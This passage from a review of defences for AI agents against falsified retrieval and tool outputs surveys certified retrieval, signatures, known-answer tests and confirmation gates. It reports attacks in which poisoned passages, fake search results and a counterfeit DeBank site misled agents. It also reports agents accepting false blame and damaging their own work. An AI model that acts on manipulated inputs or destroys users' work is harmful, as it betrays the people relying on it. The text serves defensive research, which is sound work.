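This limit makes it possible to prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. Xiang and colleagues proved this for 38% of one set of questions about recent news, in an evaluation that mainly allowed one false passage in ten. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. The success rate of two known attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old.

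Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, view RobustRAG's accuracy without an attack less favourably. They argue that reducing answers to keywords discards too much information, especially from long answers. Their method keeps whole documents. The model answers from each document separately, a second model marks which pairs of answers contradict each other, and the software looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. In a tie, it prefers documents the search engine ranked higher. For example, if the tied sets are documents 1, 2 and 3 and documents 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3.

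If the second model never made a mistake, this method would keep exactly the true documents whenever fewer than half were false. If the model makes occasional mistakes, the proof covers attacks on at most a fifth of the documents and guarantees success only with high probability. The second model used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on deliberately difficult examples. The method is also slower than ordinary retrieval, since ten documents require ten answers and 45 comparisons.

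Shen, Imana and colleagues rely on search rankings because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, whereas Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate the ranking too. Both methods need the false documents to be a minority. They are also a minority in the tests of a later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), where by default one of the eight retrieved texts is false (20%, rounded down to a whole text).

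That condition fails in several of the experiments described earlier. Yang and colleagues' software falsified every search result, so a vote would have confirmed the falsehood. In the task about suppliers' safety certificates, no true document stated the answer, so a vote among documents would have favoured the one false document that did. As with the protected meters in a power grid, an agent needs enough trustworthy inputs to determine the answer. A single genuine source, such as the official DeBank site in Zscaler's test, can be enough if the agent can identify it.

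### What a signature proves

To identify a genuine source, an agent needs evidence that an attacker can't forge. Galileo's OSNMA, which authenticates satellite navigation messages, can provide such evidence to millions of receivers that send nothing back. Galileo sends its navigation data with short codes computed from a secret key. About 30 seconds later it broadcasts the key, and the receiver uses the key to check the codes. A digital signature links the series of keys to Galileo.

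Anyone can forge a code once its key is public, so the receiver needs a clock accurate to within about 30 seconds to reject codes that arrive too late. This check cannot detect a genuine signal replayed after a tiny fraction of a second, although that delay is enough to falsify a distance measurement.

Ranganathan and colleagues make the same point about military signals, which use secret codes but can still be recorded and replayed. Their receiver, SPREE, instead checks for signs of two versions of a satellite's signal arriving at once, because the genuine signal is usually still present beneath the counterfeit. In their tests, even the seamless takeover described earlier could move SPREE's reported position by no more than 1 kilometre. That could still be enough to run a ship aground, but the possible error with an ordinary receiver is unlimited.

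An agent has an advantage over a satellite receiver because it can send a request. The invoice agent could ask a bank for the current exchange rate and include a random number in the request. The bank would sign a reply containing the rate, the two currencies, the time and the random number. An old reply wouldn't contain that number, so a replay would fail. Someone could still intercept the new reply and pass it on a moment later, but this would do no harm because the signed rate would be unchanged.

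The signature proves that the reply came from someone with the bank's key. If a clerk enters 1.19 instead of 1.14, the bank will sign the wrong rate. Similarly, a secure web connection shows that a page came from a certain address, but the fraudulent copy of DeBank had its own address. If an attacker registered an invented package name and signed the software, the signature would correctly show that it came from the attacker. The agent still needs a trustworthy way to find out which bank, website or publisher it should deal with.

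Software outside the model should check the signature. If the result reaches the model only as the text "verified", an attacker can write the same text. In Choi and colleagues' tests of forged records, only a system that tracked the origin of data throughout the task stopped every forgery, but it completed little more than a third of ordinary tasks.

### Questions with known answers

An agent can test a tool by giving it a task whose result the agent already knows, such as having a code executor print the number 1. None of the remedies that Yang and colleagues tested instructed agents to do this.

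The method is less reliable when a tool is wrong only occasionally. If a tool returns false answers at random 5% of the time, 20 test questions have a 64% chance of revealing at least one. An attacker who falsifies only the exchange rate will pass tests on any other subject, such as capital cities. The attacker therefore must not be able to tell the test questions from real ones, for the same reason that the watermark in the water-tank test has to be secret. The invoice agent could ask for several past exchange rates already on record in its software, but an attacker who falsifies only today's rate would still go undetected.

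### Stopping an action instead of a belief

Mao and colleagues tested two defences that work even when the agent believes the falsehood. The first was a gate that held back destructive commands until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed the command a second time. The second was the same gate, but active only when the agent's recent messages suggested that it was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four agent programs.

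| Defence | Agent accepted the blame | Agent damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on all irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate only after warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The evidence rule was best at preventing agents from accepting the blame, but both gates allowed slightly less damage. Mao and colleagues tested the defences only with false accusations, so the results don't show how many necessary deletions the gates would delay.

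Human confirmation depends on what the reviewer can see, and in Choi and colleagues' demonstration the approval request repeated the attacker's lie. In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind survey of attacks on agents, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues also expect attackers to exploit "approval fatigue", when a reviewer who has approved many harmless requests stops examining them. Requiring approval only for irreversible or unusual actions reduces the number of requests.

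A fixed limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement or a reviewer's attention. A spending limit of $1 would have stopped Zscaler's test agents from buying the fraudulent $3 licence key, but it would also have blocked genuine purchases above $1. The invoice agent could pay known suppliers up to a set amount and hold any payment to a new account for a day, which would give the real supplier time to object.

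### Should the model or the system do the checking?

Researchers disagree about where the main effort should go. Yang and colleagues want developers to build agents that assess tool outputs instead of assuming they are reliable. Some results suggest that models could learn to do this. Yang and colleagues' probes found that the models already contained the information needed to recognise false calculations, and Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its work about a fifth as often as MiniMax-M2.7 when falsely accused. However, the training they tried barely reduced adoption. A model also can't learn to recognise a false claim that looks the same as a true one, as the claims about invented people did. In those cases it can at most learn to say that it is unsure.

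Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that the problem is in the architecture, because an agent repeatedly observes, interprets, decides and acts, but nothing authenticates what it observes. They conclude that developers can't add integrity later and that better models won't supply it. Mao and colleagues' results support the idea that the software around the model matters. Grok 4.5 damaged its work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode. Removing copied news reports before the model saw them also worked better than telling small models about the copying.

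Schneier and Raghavan say that developers can have only two of three qualities: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." The tests partly support this. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are slower, and the data-tracking system that stopped every forgery lost much of its usefulness. But the evidence rule was only a few lines of instruction and prevented most of the damage in its tests, so developers can gain some security with little effort. One reader of the essay objected to its claim that reliable systems can't rest on unreliable foundations, pointing out that shops and hospitals work well although fallible people run them. RobustRAG similarly produces a dependable answer when some of its passages are false, as long as most of the useful ones are true.

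Schneier and Raghavan themselves doubt that signatures are enough, and ask, "How do you sign semantics?" Authentication can show that a bank sent a rate, but someone or something still has to judge whether the rate makes sense.

Franklin and colleagues recommend combining defences in the model, the system and the web. They propose training models on adversarial examples, filtering sources before the agent reads them, scanning content and monitoring the agent's output. They also propose web standards that let sites mark content intended for AI, reputation scores for websites, and citations that users can check. Mao and colleagues' results give some support for combining defences, because the evidence rule and the gates were strongest at different stages. However, Mao and colleagues tested each defence separately.

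The survey reports no experiments on its proposed web standards or reputation scores, and its list of attacks suggests how they might fail. An attacker can create many false identities to manipulate a reputation system. If agents have to identify themselves to websites, a dishonest site can show them a different page than it shows people. A user who followed the agent's citation would then find a harmless page without the false claim.
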